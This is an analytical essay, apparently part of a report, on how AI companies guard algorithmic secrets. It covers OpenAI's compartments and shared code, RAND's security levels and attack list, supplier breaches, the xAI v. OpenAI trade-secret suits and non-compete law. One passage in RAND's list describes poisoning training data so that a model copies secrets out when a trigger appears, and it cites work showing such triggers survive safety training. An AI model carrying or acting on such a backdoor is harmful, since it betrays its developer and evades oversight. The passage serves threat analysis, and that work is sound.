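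SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays one person's complaint to the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing", along with reports of slower work between teams. With an all-or-nothing tent, someone who needs one result gets either no answer or a lot of information unrelated to their job. The same person said that OpenAI had since started to admit people to particular parts of a project.

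An OpenAI spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company was "investing heavily" in security and privacy, as City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports. OpenAI denied that it was reacting to any specific incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The Financial Times's sources said the effort began in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek's January 2025 release. If DeepSeek was the reason, need-to-know tents were an odd response, because OpenAI accused it of distillation, which works through the product OpenAI sells and doesn't require access to internal information.

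In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and required more approvals before release. The company said its teams could still publish. Six months is a sensible delay because, on the middle estimates of how fast methods improve, a 2x method stays ahead for about five to eight months, so most or all of its advantage is gone by the time the paper appears.

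Chinese companies restrict staff travel as well as papers. The Decoder mentions reports that DeepSeek's employees have had to hand in their passports and that the Chinese government has advised AI specialists against visiting the United States and its allies. American companies could not easily copy this. Their nearest equivalent is requiring staff to get approval before travelling, which RAND includes only in its two highest levels.

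### OpenAI's shared code and other reports from 2026

In the 2026 reports, OpenAI's tents look like exceptions in a fairly open company. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* summarises a Reuters investigation, according to which much of the company's code was in a single shared store, or "monorepo". Employees with access could see technical details of many projects, including ones unrelated to their work, and some research notes were also available on GitHub and Slack. Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that five people told Reuters staff had taken such worries to the company's leaders and board, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

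OpenAI replied that its most sensitive projects are in separate systems with restricted access, and that the shared store contains neither the model weights nor all of the critical information. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI probably did close off a few projects such as o1 while leaving its ordinary research code open to many engineers. But a competitor might learn a lot from ordinary code, which probably includes the data filters and the fixes that stop a long training run from collapsing.

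Outsiders apparently found ways in too. In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report that independent security researchers found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and others that would have exposed internal code. The researchers said the company at first disregarded their reports. Bugs that expose messages can defeat a tent even if its servers stay secure, because people inside a project discuss it in messages.

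OpenAI has since put more effort into security. In August 2026 an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. In November the company said it had raised its rewards for reporting flaws to as much as $172,000. Will DePue, a researcher who had resigned in April, doubted that AI companies would go far enough. He wrote that with competition so tense, their leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security".

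In October 2026 the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with planting an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to the court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. The charge is unproven, and his lawyers did not respond to reporters. The filing as reported concerns executives' plans more than training methods. Still, a recorder in that room would record people who have access to every compartment, so it would bypass need-to-know restrictions.

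### Safety researchers and outside evaluators

Secrecy rules also determine what people who check AI models for dangers can see. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about its models' internal designs, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear.

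OpenAI said the three researchers it dismissed had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* notes that the company did not specify what they had mishandled or how. The three said they never received a written explanation. They had been warning colleagues about possible new architectures that could make models more capable but harder to monitor. In a later statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, again without details. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule, or whether the rule covered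 something that safety specialists elsewhere ought to know.

Anthropic has publicly described limits on what it shares with outside evaluators. In October it agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. It told its employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it said had a high risk of leaking. OpenAI ran a trial with METR and Redwood Research, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Under both arrangements the company decides which secrets an evaluator may learn or pass on. That is easy to defend for a method that makes training cheaper, but harder for an architecture that makes a model's reasoning unreadable, because evaluators would need to know about it to do their job.

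### RAND's list of attacks

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out more systematically what a company's rules would have to cover. The RAND team held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten experts attended in person. Ten more filled in worksheets, and the team interviewed eight people afterwards. The team listed 44 ways to steal an algorithmic secret, grouped into nine categories. They range from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and a military takeover of the building.

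Thirty-eight of these come from RAND's 2024 report on weights. The six additions matter mainly because a secret can be small enough to see or hear:

- former employees, who may not realise that what they remember is confidential;
- elicitation, in which a spy draws out information through friendly conversation, perhaps at a conference dinner;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- hidden cameras or microphones inside it;
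- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder;
- poisoning the data that a company trains its own models on, so that a model later copies secrets to a less secure place when it meets a trigger.

The poisoning attack is speculative. Security staff at AI companies told RAND that they worried about it, and an Anthropic experiment showed that such a trigger can stay hidden in a model through safety training. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe no actual theft of this kind. Reading screens doesn't require such sophistication. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers who looked around offices obtained sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

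The experts were most concerned about people, including employees who accidentally give something away in a talk or a casual chat. They also rated several attacks as feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, learning from former employees and slipping malicious code into the free software that AI development depends on. These attacks rely more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Dealing with them is a better first use of a company's money than buying shielding against radio eavesdropping.

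### Dr. Chen's question at each level

RAND defines five insight security levels (ISLs), each meant to stop a stronger type of attacker than the last. To show how they differ, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues return to Dr. Chen, the data researcher in their invented company who wanted to know how a training recipe depends on the mix of text and got the entire recipe in a chat channel. Her team has to decide what data to collect next.

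| Level | Attacker that it should stop | Size of the attack, at most | What Dr. Chen receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | The full recipe |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | A summary, through her manager |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | A sanitised summary, through a monitored channel |
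| ISL4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | The same, marked so that a leak can be traced to her |
| ISL5 | The strongest states' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | The same, on a drive that two people carry over |

At ISL1, the company has ordinary good security, with encrypted messages, monitored computers and proper logins, but no compartments. Dr. Chen opens the training team's files and reads the recipe. This time nothing leaks through a personal laptop, but any employee could do what she did, and so could anyone who stole an employee's password.

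At ISL2 she has no access to those files. She asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team. The head decides that she needs only a description of how the recipe's efficiency changes with the data. No software enforces this decision, so it depends on managers being careful and on colleagues not sharing more than they should. The company also encrypts every device that holds secrets, bans sending secrets by personal email, and has a formal exit procedure for departing staff.

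Compartments become formal at ISL3. Each has a codeword (ALPINE for the training recipe, SUMMIT for data), its own confidentiality agreement, and a member list that the login system enforces. The owner of ALPINE has to approve Dr. Chen's request, and a researcher in ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. Monitoring software records the transfer and raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An employee who asked several compartments for material would leave a record of doing so. Staff may no longer use their own devices for research or plug in USB sticks, and the security team screens recruits and makes spot checks.

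At ISL4, the company assumes that a foreign state may already have an agent on its staff. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so someone who fully controls every SUMMIT server still cannot read ALPINE's files. Two people have to approve Dr. Chen's request. Her copy contains a unique mark, and the operating system tracks any document she bases on it and blocks unauthorised exports. The company may also give different people slightly different versions of a recipe, so that it can tell whose version has leaked. Staff need permission for foreign travel, and they have to report relationships that could expose them to pressure and submit articles and some social media posts for review. They may not use AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers.

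At ISL5, Dr. Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who are allowed to know it exists but not to see its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a physical drive at a fixed meeting point. The two compartments have separate buildings, networks and suppliers. Nobody may work on the secrets from home, and some staff might have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company would probably need government help with this, including security clearances.

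Four of the five levels give her almost the same description of how efficiency varies with the data. The higher levels reduce the number of people who could steal the recipe, and presumably make her wait longer. They also make it harder for anyone to notice that she has asked the wrong question. At ISL2 the head of the training team can ask her what she is trying to decide. At ISL5 the people who write the answer cannot, like the Chicago physicists who answered "ten miles" when du Pont asked them about safe distances.

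The scenario also assumes that the summary is harmless. If Ho is right that most progress comes from better data, knowing which mixture of text makes a recipe efficient could be worth more to a competitor than knowing the recipe's settings. That mixture might also be described in a single sentence. Whoever sanitises a document has to know which part is valuable, and the ALPINE researchers, who think mostly about training, may well get this wrong.

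### What the levels rest on

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present the levels as a rough tool for comparison and advise companies against using them as a compliance checklist. The experts judged whether each attack was feasible for each type of attacker and whether defences could counter it. RAND converted their yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale and adjusted the levels where attack and defence seemed out of balance. RAND refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix contains only the Dr. Chen scenarios, so readers cannot see how close the judgements were. As far as the public record shows, nobody has built the higher levels around an AI company's methods and then had a capable team attack them. RAND claims only that ISL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

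The experts agreed that algorithmic secrets need compartments and that insiders and human spying are among the main dangers, and they mostly agreed on what belongs in ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about physical protection. Those from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world called them essential against attacks by states. The intelligence specialists have seen more of these attacks, but they have worked mainly for governments, which do not lose customers when they work more slowly.

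Workshop participants disagreed most about lost productivity. Advocates of strict security accepted that it greatly reduced productivity, and those who stressed this loss accepted that the threat was real. The dispute was over whether protecting a particular company's secrets justified the loss. The workshop could not settle that because it produced no estimate of how much any security level slows research.

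RAND does not say which secrets deserve which level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice to each company and name some considerations, including how likely others are to discover the same thing. This matters a lot because stopping leaks does little to keep an idea secret for longer if rivals will soon find it themselves. ISL4 would be wasted on such an idea, but it might be justified for a list of failed experiments. A company has to guess which kind of secret it has while the idea is new. It also has to start on the buildings and vetting, which can take years, long before it has the secrets they will protect.

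Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, which makes OpenAI hard to place. Fingerprint scanners and offline computers belong to ISL4, and a tent with a list of members is much like an ISL3 compartment. But if the monorepo was as open as Reuters' sources say, some of the company's methods had no more protection than at ISL1. A company may reasonably protect some secrets more than others, as RAND allows. The risk is that a secret from a tent ends up in the shared code once the project is over and other teams start to use it.

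### Secrets held by suppliers

Companies also share secrets with businesses whose staff they do not manage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention cloud providers, makers of chat and code-sharing tools, security software that can read a company's code, and contractors, and they cite the theft of US government personnel records through credentials stolen from a subcontractor. For AI developers, the list should also include firms that recruit people to write and grade training examples. A developer's order can reveal what it wants its next model to be good at, and its grading instructions can reveal how it defines a good answer.

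One of these firms, Mercor, confirmed a breach in spring 2026. The attackers got in through malicious code that somebody had added to LiteLLM, a free program many companies use to connect their software to AI models. Mercor's customers included leading AI developers, and Wired reported that Meta stopped working with the firm while it investigated. The developers have not said publicly whether the attackers learned anything about their methods, so the breach is better evidence that this route exists than of how much developers could lose through it.

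Hackers had used this route before, and RAND's examples include a malicious package that they slipped into test versions of PyTorch, the AI programming tool, in December 2022. From ISL3 up, RAND calls for companies to review each piece of outside software and keep it at a set version, which might well have stopped the LiteLLM code. But Mercor was the company that needed to do this, and a developer could have followed every ISL4 rule in its own offices and still lost its grading instructions. RAND wrote its levels for developers to apply to themselves, and only ISL5 calls for different suppliers for different compartments. Firms like Mercor instead collect material from several competing developers in one place.

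A developer can limit the damage from leaks by dividing its data orders among suppliers and telling each as little as possible. This may work fairly well for individual graders. Like the operators at Oak Ridge, a chemist who grades chemistry answers doesn't need to know what the grades are for. It is harder to withhold information from the supplier's managers, because they have to find suitable experts and check their work. If the largest companies really spend billions of dollars on data, much of what they know about making it must pass through these suppliers.

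### Fewer people on each problem

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (early 2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that AI companies should concentrate on guarding model weights. Engineers can build systems that let many employees use a model while almost nobody can copy it. He suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much. Dividing research into compartments would also put fewer "eyeballs" on each problem. He accepts that some algorithmic secrets are worth protecting for a time.

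Brundage particularly objects to the most extreme measures. Foreign citizens do much of the important work at American AI companies, so requiring everyone to hold a security clearance is not viable. RAND's ISL5 has a similar rule, but only for a company's most sensitive secrets. Brundage also thinks that AI research, unlike the upkeep of an old nuclear weapon, depends on conversation, and that a company could destroy its advantage by trying to protect it.

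RAND argues for strict compartments because they make theft harder. In a company without them, one bribed employee or one stolen password may be enough to expose its secrets. At ISL5, a foreign intelligence service has to run a separate operation against each compartment, and a recruited insider can hand over only one of them. OpenAI's shared code store, as Reuters' sources describe it, was close to the opposite extreme, so an insider like the one prosecutors describe would have had access to a great deal of material.

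The length of a company's lead decides much of this argument. Suppose that a company is L years ahead of a rival and that, without compartments, leaks would wipe out the whole lead once a year. Let q be the share of the lead that compartments save, and s the fraction by which they slow research. A year of slower work costs the company s years of progress and saves it q × L years, so the compartments are worthwhile if

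s < q × L

The rate at which methods improve, about which little is known, cancels out. Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. With a lead of three months (L = 0.25) and compartments that prevent half the loss, any slowdown above 12.5 percent does more harm than good. He mentions a 50 percent slowdown as plainly untenable, and on these figures it would do more harm than good even if the compartments were perfect. Aschenbrenner expected leads of several years over China. With a lead of two years (L = 2), compartments that save half the lead would justify any slowdown short of a complete stop.

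The calculation favours secrecy in some ways, since it assumes that a rival can use a stolen method immediately and would not have found it alone. But it leaves out the risk to the public if a dangerous method reaches people who would misuse it, which could justify a slowdown that makes no commercial sense. Still, it suggests that the same rule can be too strict against a competitor in San Francisco and worthwhile against one in China, if the Chinese company is further behind. A company cannot apply different rules to the two, because the same engineers know the secrets that both want.

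Nobody has published a measurement of s for an AI company. The people who complained about OpenAI's tents reported slower work but gave no figure. Companies could roughly estimate s by comparing similar projects inside and outside a tent, though they probably wouldn't publish the result. They would also have to count the researchers who leave because of the rules. Brundage worries that strict security could drive researchers to a competitor, and they would take what they know with them.

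## xAI against OpenAI, and know-how that moves with staff and conversation

When researchers leave for a competitor, their former company can try to protect what they know through trade secret law. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets it sue in federal court. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has done so twice over the methods behind its Grok 4 model. It won an order within a week against an engineer who was about to join OpenAI, but a judge has twice dismissed its suit against OpenAI itself.

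### Acquisition, disclosure and use

Under the act, a trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known or easy to find out, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. Frontier developers' private training methods easily meet this test, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. Records of failed experiments can qualify too. The drafters of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, wrote that their definition covers research showing that a process will not work.

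The owner must also show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret unlawfully. If an engineer leaves with a training recipe, her new employer acquires it unlawfully by stealing it, paying a bribe for it or persuading her to break a promise of confidentiality. The employer discloses the recipe by passing it on, and uses it by training a model with it. In each case, the employer is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that somebody obtained the recipe improperly or broke a promise by sharing it. An employer may lawfully work out the same recipe independently.

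Courts apply these tests separately to the engineer and the employer, which is why xAI could do well against the engineer but badly against the employer.

### The order against Li

Xuechen Li, one of xAI's first engineers, worked on reinforcement learning and post-training for Grok 4. In the summer of 2025, he accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, stealing trade secrets, violating California's computer-access law and committing fraud. xAI alleged that he had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), he resigned three days after selling about $7 million of company shares. xAI said he later admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present.

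Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer conceded at a hearing on 2 September that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order. The order barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. xAI has not proved its allegations at trial. Because Li also faces a criminal investigation, he has invoked his constitutional right not to answer when asked whether he shared xAI's secrets with OpenAI.

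### Why the judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI twice

xAI's case against OpenAI began with a pattern. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI for OpenAI in quick succession, and two of them had allegedly copied source code and other confidential material. Several had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter through the encrypted messaging app Signal, according to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI*.

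OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge takes the plaintiff's factual claims as true and decides whether they make a plausible case. Neither side has yet had to hand over internal documents, which happens during discovery.

Judge Rita Lin granted OpenAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit on 24 February 2026, with leave to amend. xAI had described what its former employees did before joining OpenAI, but not what OpenAI did. She found "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them" to copy the code, as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. Before the ruling, she had said that treating one engineer's copying as proof of use would come "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*.

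An employer can also be liable for what its staff do in the course of their jobs. But xAI had no facts showing that anybody had used its secrets while working at OpenAI, and Li never started there. As Mondaq points out, because the order kept Li from working at OpenAI, xAI could not argue that OpenAI had used his knowledge.

xAI said it could not find evidence of encouragement until discovery, and asked for a six-month pause to look for it. Lin refused on 9 March because a company should investigate before it sues, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

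xAI then rewrote its complaint around one event, a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI typically asks candidates to present a past project. xAI alleged that OpenAI had pursued Li because it lagged behind in his specialities, and that engineers from those fields had interviewed him during the talk. US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* lists what xAI said was in the slides. They covered xAI's training recipes, a comparison of which methods had worked best, and problems that xAI had found in its own training. If that is accurate, a competitor could have learned from one talk which experiments to skip.

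Lin dismissed the suit again on 15 June, this time without letting xAI amend it. She held that asking a candidate to discuss previous work is routine and does not amount to asking for secrets. If it did, any employer that interviewed an experienced person would risk a lawsuit.

She also found too little to show that OpenAI's engineers knew they were hearing trade secrets. xAI relied on the words "confidential material" on the first page of the slides, but Li might not have shown that page or read it aloud. If he did, his interviewers might have thought the label referred to the recruiting process, which he had promised OpenAI to keep confidential, or to material that was sensitive but not a trade secret. xAI had no facts to rule out any of these possibilities, and it had not filed a copy of the slides or claimed that Li displayed them. Lin contrasted this with a 2019 case in which a company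 had allegedly received a report that carried Genentech's name and the words "Internal Only".

This is a demanding standard when the listeners do the same job as the speaker. A post-training specialist who hears which recipes worked best on a competitor's newest model can probably guess that the competitor wants them kept secret. But a lot depends on how much detail Li gave, which Lin could not tell without the slides. By mid-2025 it was widely known that developers trained models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, whereas the settings and the failures would have been valuable.

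xAI would have lost even if OpenAI had known, Lin added, because it alleged only "passive receipt". Hearing a secret could at most count as acquiring it, and she read the act as requiring active conduct for that. She relied partly on a California ruling from 2010, which reasoned that people do not ordinarily acquire things inadvertently. xAI cited a federal appeals decision that defined acquiring as coming into possession. Lin replied that the decision interpreted Idaho's law and did not address the difference between actively obtaining something and merely receiving it.

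OpenAI could still have broken the law by using what it heard if it knew that Li was revealing xAI's secrets. But if the owner of a secret cannot sue a company for hearing it, the owner has to prove that the company used it.

### The appeal

xAI filed a notice of appeal on 13 July, hours before OpenAI asked the court to make it pay about $1 million in legal fees, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. OpenAI called the suit part of a "campaign of harassment" by Musk, who had lost a separate case against the company in May, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Lin refused the fees on 30 September. Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reports that she found xAI's claims inadequate but not "objectively specious". A developer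 with similar suspicions can therefore sue with less fear of having to pay the other side's lawyers.

In its opening brief, reported in August, xAI argued that Lin had misapplied the act and discounted supporting allegations from former employees, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). As far as the public record shows, the appeals court has not ruled. By October 2026, Li had been gone for about 14 months. That is nearly twice as long as a 2x method stays ahead, even if methods improve only threefold a year. A win on appeal could therefore bring xAI money but not restore its old advantage.

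### Proving use inside a trained model

If the suit had gone ahead, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used what Li or the others knew. In ordinary cases, the owner of a secret can often detect its use from outside the rival company, as when a competitor starts calling the customers on a stolen list. A court let the design software company Autodesk pursue a rival whose program had the same bugs as its own. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* gives these examples and argues that AI offers few such signs, because even a model's developers cannot fully explain how it works.

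A training recipe affects the finished model only through its weights, and nobody can work out from those billions of learned numbers which recipe produced them. It would be even harder to prove that a company had used knowledge of a competitor's failed experiments, because the company would have used it by not running them.

The law firm considers it more promising to argue that a competitor progressed too fast to have worked independently. In 2019, the self-driving car company WeRide obtained a court order against AllRide, a company founded by WeRide's former chief executive. AllRide had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a WeRide employee's last day, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed it independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front of the roof, like WeRide but unlike most competitors.

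A ten-week turnaround would be much weaker evidence of theft for a language model. DeepSeek took about that long to follow o1-preview with a reasoning model, probably because it had already started work. A judge who reasoned as in the WeRide case might have found theft when DeepSeek probably had only a useful hint.

Internal records would be better evidence than the model. Code histories, messages and an engineer's saved exchanges with a coding agent could show when an idea arrived and who brought it. Courts normally open such records only in discovery, which xAI never reached. The leaks in the A-12 case give developers good reason to resist opening them. A rule that gave any suspicious competitor access to OpenAI's training records might cause more leaks than it helped to punish.

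### Linwei Ding's 2,000 pages

Trade secret theft is easier to prosecute when somebody copies documents. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. According to the US Justice Department, he copied more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres between May 2022 and April 2023. He pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. At the time, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese company, and he later founded a Chinese company of his own.

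The criminal statute covers copying a trade secret with intent to benefit someone other than its owner, so prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had built anything from the files. For the espionage counts, they had to show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government. As evidence of this, they had his application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he wrote that he would help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure.

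Ding's lawyer argued that the documents were not trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury disagreed, but the argument gives companies a legal as well as a practical reason to limit which employees can read a document. If every employee can read it, the company may struggle to convince a court that it took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

Google discovered the theft only in late December 2023, about eight months after the last upload, when it learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company. He left records because he could not have memorised 2,000 pages. If he had taken an idea as short as the Chinchilla finding, he would have left no upload to trace. Trade secret law therefore works best for large secrets, which are already the easiest to guard.

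It gives much less protection against what a departing employee remembers. In a 2020 case that Apple won as the defendant, a California court held that a company may not sue a former employee for using their own knowledge to benefit a new employer. According to a later article on Mondaq, the court reasoned that such a suit would impose an after-the-fact ban on competing. Apple is now suing OpenAI over hardware secrets.

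### California's ban on non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause stops an employee from working for competitors for some time after leaving. California makes these clauses void, and since January 2024 it has applied the ban to agreements signed in other states and let employees sue over them. Its courts also reject the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, under which judges in some other states can treat a move as unlawful because the employee could not do the new job without using the old employer's secrets. This leaves California companies with few remedies besides trade secret suits when employees leave. Mondaq reports that American companies filed a record 1,552 federal trade secret cases in 2025, about 20 percent more than in 2024.

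The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's ban on non-compete agreements helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook the computer industry around Boston, where courts enforced them. Engineers carried ideas from one employer to the next, so each company lost some secrets but gained from those of other companies. No company would have chosen this alone, because each would prefer to keep its own staff while hiring from its competitors.

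Some evidence supports him. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found that workers in California's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters elsewhere. They found no such difference in other industries, which suggests that the law was not the only cause. Michigan offers a cleaner test because it began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, found that inventors there then changed jobs about 8 percent less often, relative to inventors in comparable states. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, studied changes in state law between 1991 and 2014 and found that an average-sized move towards enforcement reduced patenting by 16 to 19 percent over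 the next ten years.

The opposing argument is that companies invest less in research if departing staff can take the results with them. Conti (2014), in *Do Non-Competition Agreements Lead Firms to Pursue Risky R&D Projects?*, found that companies in states with stricter enforcement of non-competes took on riskier research. On balance the evidence favours the ban on non-competes, at least for the industry as a whole, but it relies mostly on patents, and AI companies keep secret many methods that they could patent. Faster progress across the industry also does little for a government that wants to stay ahead of another country, since ideas that move freely around San Francisco are easier for foreign spies to pick up.

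### Paid leave at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is based in London, where courts enforce non-competes that are no wider than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that the company kept some staff from joining competitors for up to a year, and that six months was common for people working on its Gemini models. Some received their salary throughout. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that despairing staff contacted him every week to ask how to escape these terms. Google said it used non-competes selectively.

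If methods improve threefold a year, the methods a researcher knows are behind by a factor of 1.7 after six months away and by a factor of three after a year. At sixfold a year, the factors are 2.4 and six. Paid leave therefore removes much of the value of knowing specific methods, although the researcher's judgement about what to try next presumably stays useful for longer. But Google also employs Gemini researchers in California, who can resign on Friday and start at OpenAI on Monday. If researchers in both places know a method, the British clauses do little to protect it.

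### The hiring contests of 2025

In California, companies have competed mainly on pay. In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer disputed that such offers were typical. The New York Times reported that Meta had agreed to pay one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Meta also spent $14.3 billion on a 49 percent stake in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to run Meta's AI work.

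In a staff memo that the press published, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described his recruits largely by the methods they had worked on. One had pioneered reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the approach behind o1, and another had led OpenAI's work on synthetic data. Wired reported that OpenAI's chief research officer told his staff it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. No one has alleged that the recruits took files. They could lead similar projects at Meta from memory and experience, including tacit knowledge that documents would not contain.

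Such pay is weak evidence of what the secrets are worth, because companies would also pay a lot for gifted people if every method were public. Staff turnover is better evidence of how often secrets leave. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's staff and 67 percent of OpenAI's were still there after two years. It also found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI.

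If people leave at a constant rate, 67 percent retention after two years means that roughly one in five leaves each year. Of 20 people at OpenAI who know a method, about four would leave each year. At Anthropic's rate, about two would. If one in four of OpenAI's leavers used the method at a competitor, it would leak about once a year. An idea that competitors would otherwise take four years to find would then stay secret for about ten months on average. The one in four is a guess, and many leavers probably take their promises seriously or move to unrelated work. A good exit procedure can remind leavers what is confidential, but they will still know it.

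### What researchers have measured about job moves

Researchers who study hiring usually check whether a company's patents start to cite an engineer's former employer after the company hires the engineer. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) did this for engineers who moved from American to foreign companies. Hiring was more likely to transfer knowledge when the engineer's expertise was far from the new employer's own, and when the engineer worked outside its core business. This suggests that OpenAI would learn less from one more reinforcement learning specialist than a company new to the field would, although the specialist could still tell OpenAI which experiments had failed elsewhere.

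*Productivity Spillovers Across Firms through Worker Mobility* (Stoyanov and Zubanov, 2012) measured productivity rather than patents in Danish manufacturing. Companies that hired from more productive ones became more productive the following year, but the average company gained only about 0.35 percent a year. An AI researcher who knows a method that gives a twofold improvement could matter far more, but the Danish figure suggests that most job moves transfer little.

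Knowledge can also flow back to the company an employee leaves. In *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, a 2010 study of the semiconductor industry, Corredoira and Rosenkopf found that companies that lost employees became more likely to cite the companies those employees had joined. A likely reason is that former colleagues stay in touch. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, knowledge may therefore flow in both directions, and an exit interview at either company would not prevent this.

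Nobody has published a comparable study of frontier AI developers. Their patents and papers leave out many important methods, so a researcher would need internal records to see what a new recruit had changed.

### Trading know-how in conversation

Engineers also exchange know-how without changing jobs. Von Hippel's 1987 study found that engineers at rival steel mills did this, and that the trading usually benefited both sides. Schrader (1991), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, surveyed managers in the American steel industry and found that they mostly behaved as if they were weighing their employer's interests. They were more willing to share information that the other person could get elsewhere, and less willing to share information that mattered a lot to competition.

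The same logic could apply to AI developers. Suppose five equal companies each have a different private method that doubles efficiency. If engineers at two of them swap methods, those two companies quadruple their efficiency and pull ahead of the other three, which have only doubled theirs. If the two were the only companies in the market, neither would gain an advantage over the other. Trading is therefore most attractive when there are many competitors.

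However, an AI company's interests can differ from its engineers'. An engineer who explains a good idea at a dinner gains a reputation and perhaps a job offer, while the employer bears the loss. Steel companies could let staff decide what to share because any one piece of know-how was worth little, but an AI researcher may know a method that saves tens of millions of dollars in compute.

The evidence that AI methods spread through conversation is mostly informed opinion, and nobody has published a count of leaks. Examples include the worries of RAND's experts and Soumith Chintala's guess about how GPT-4's design spread.

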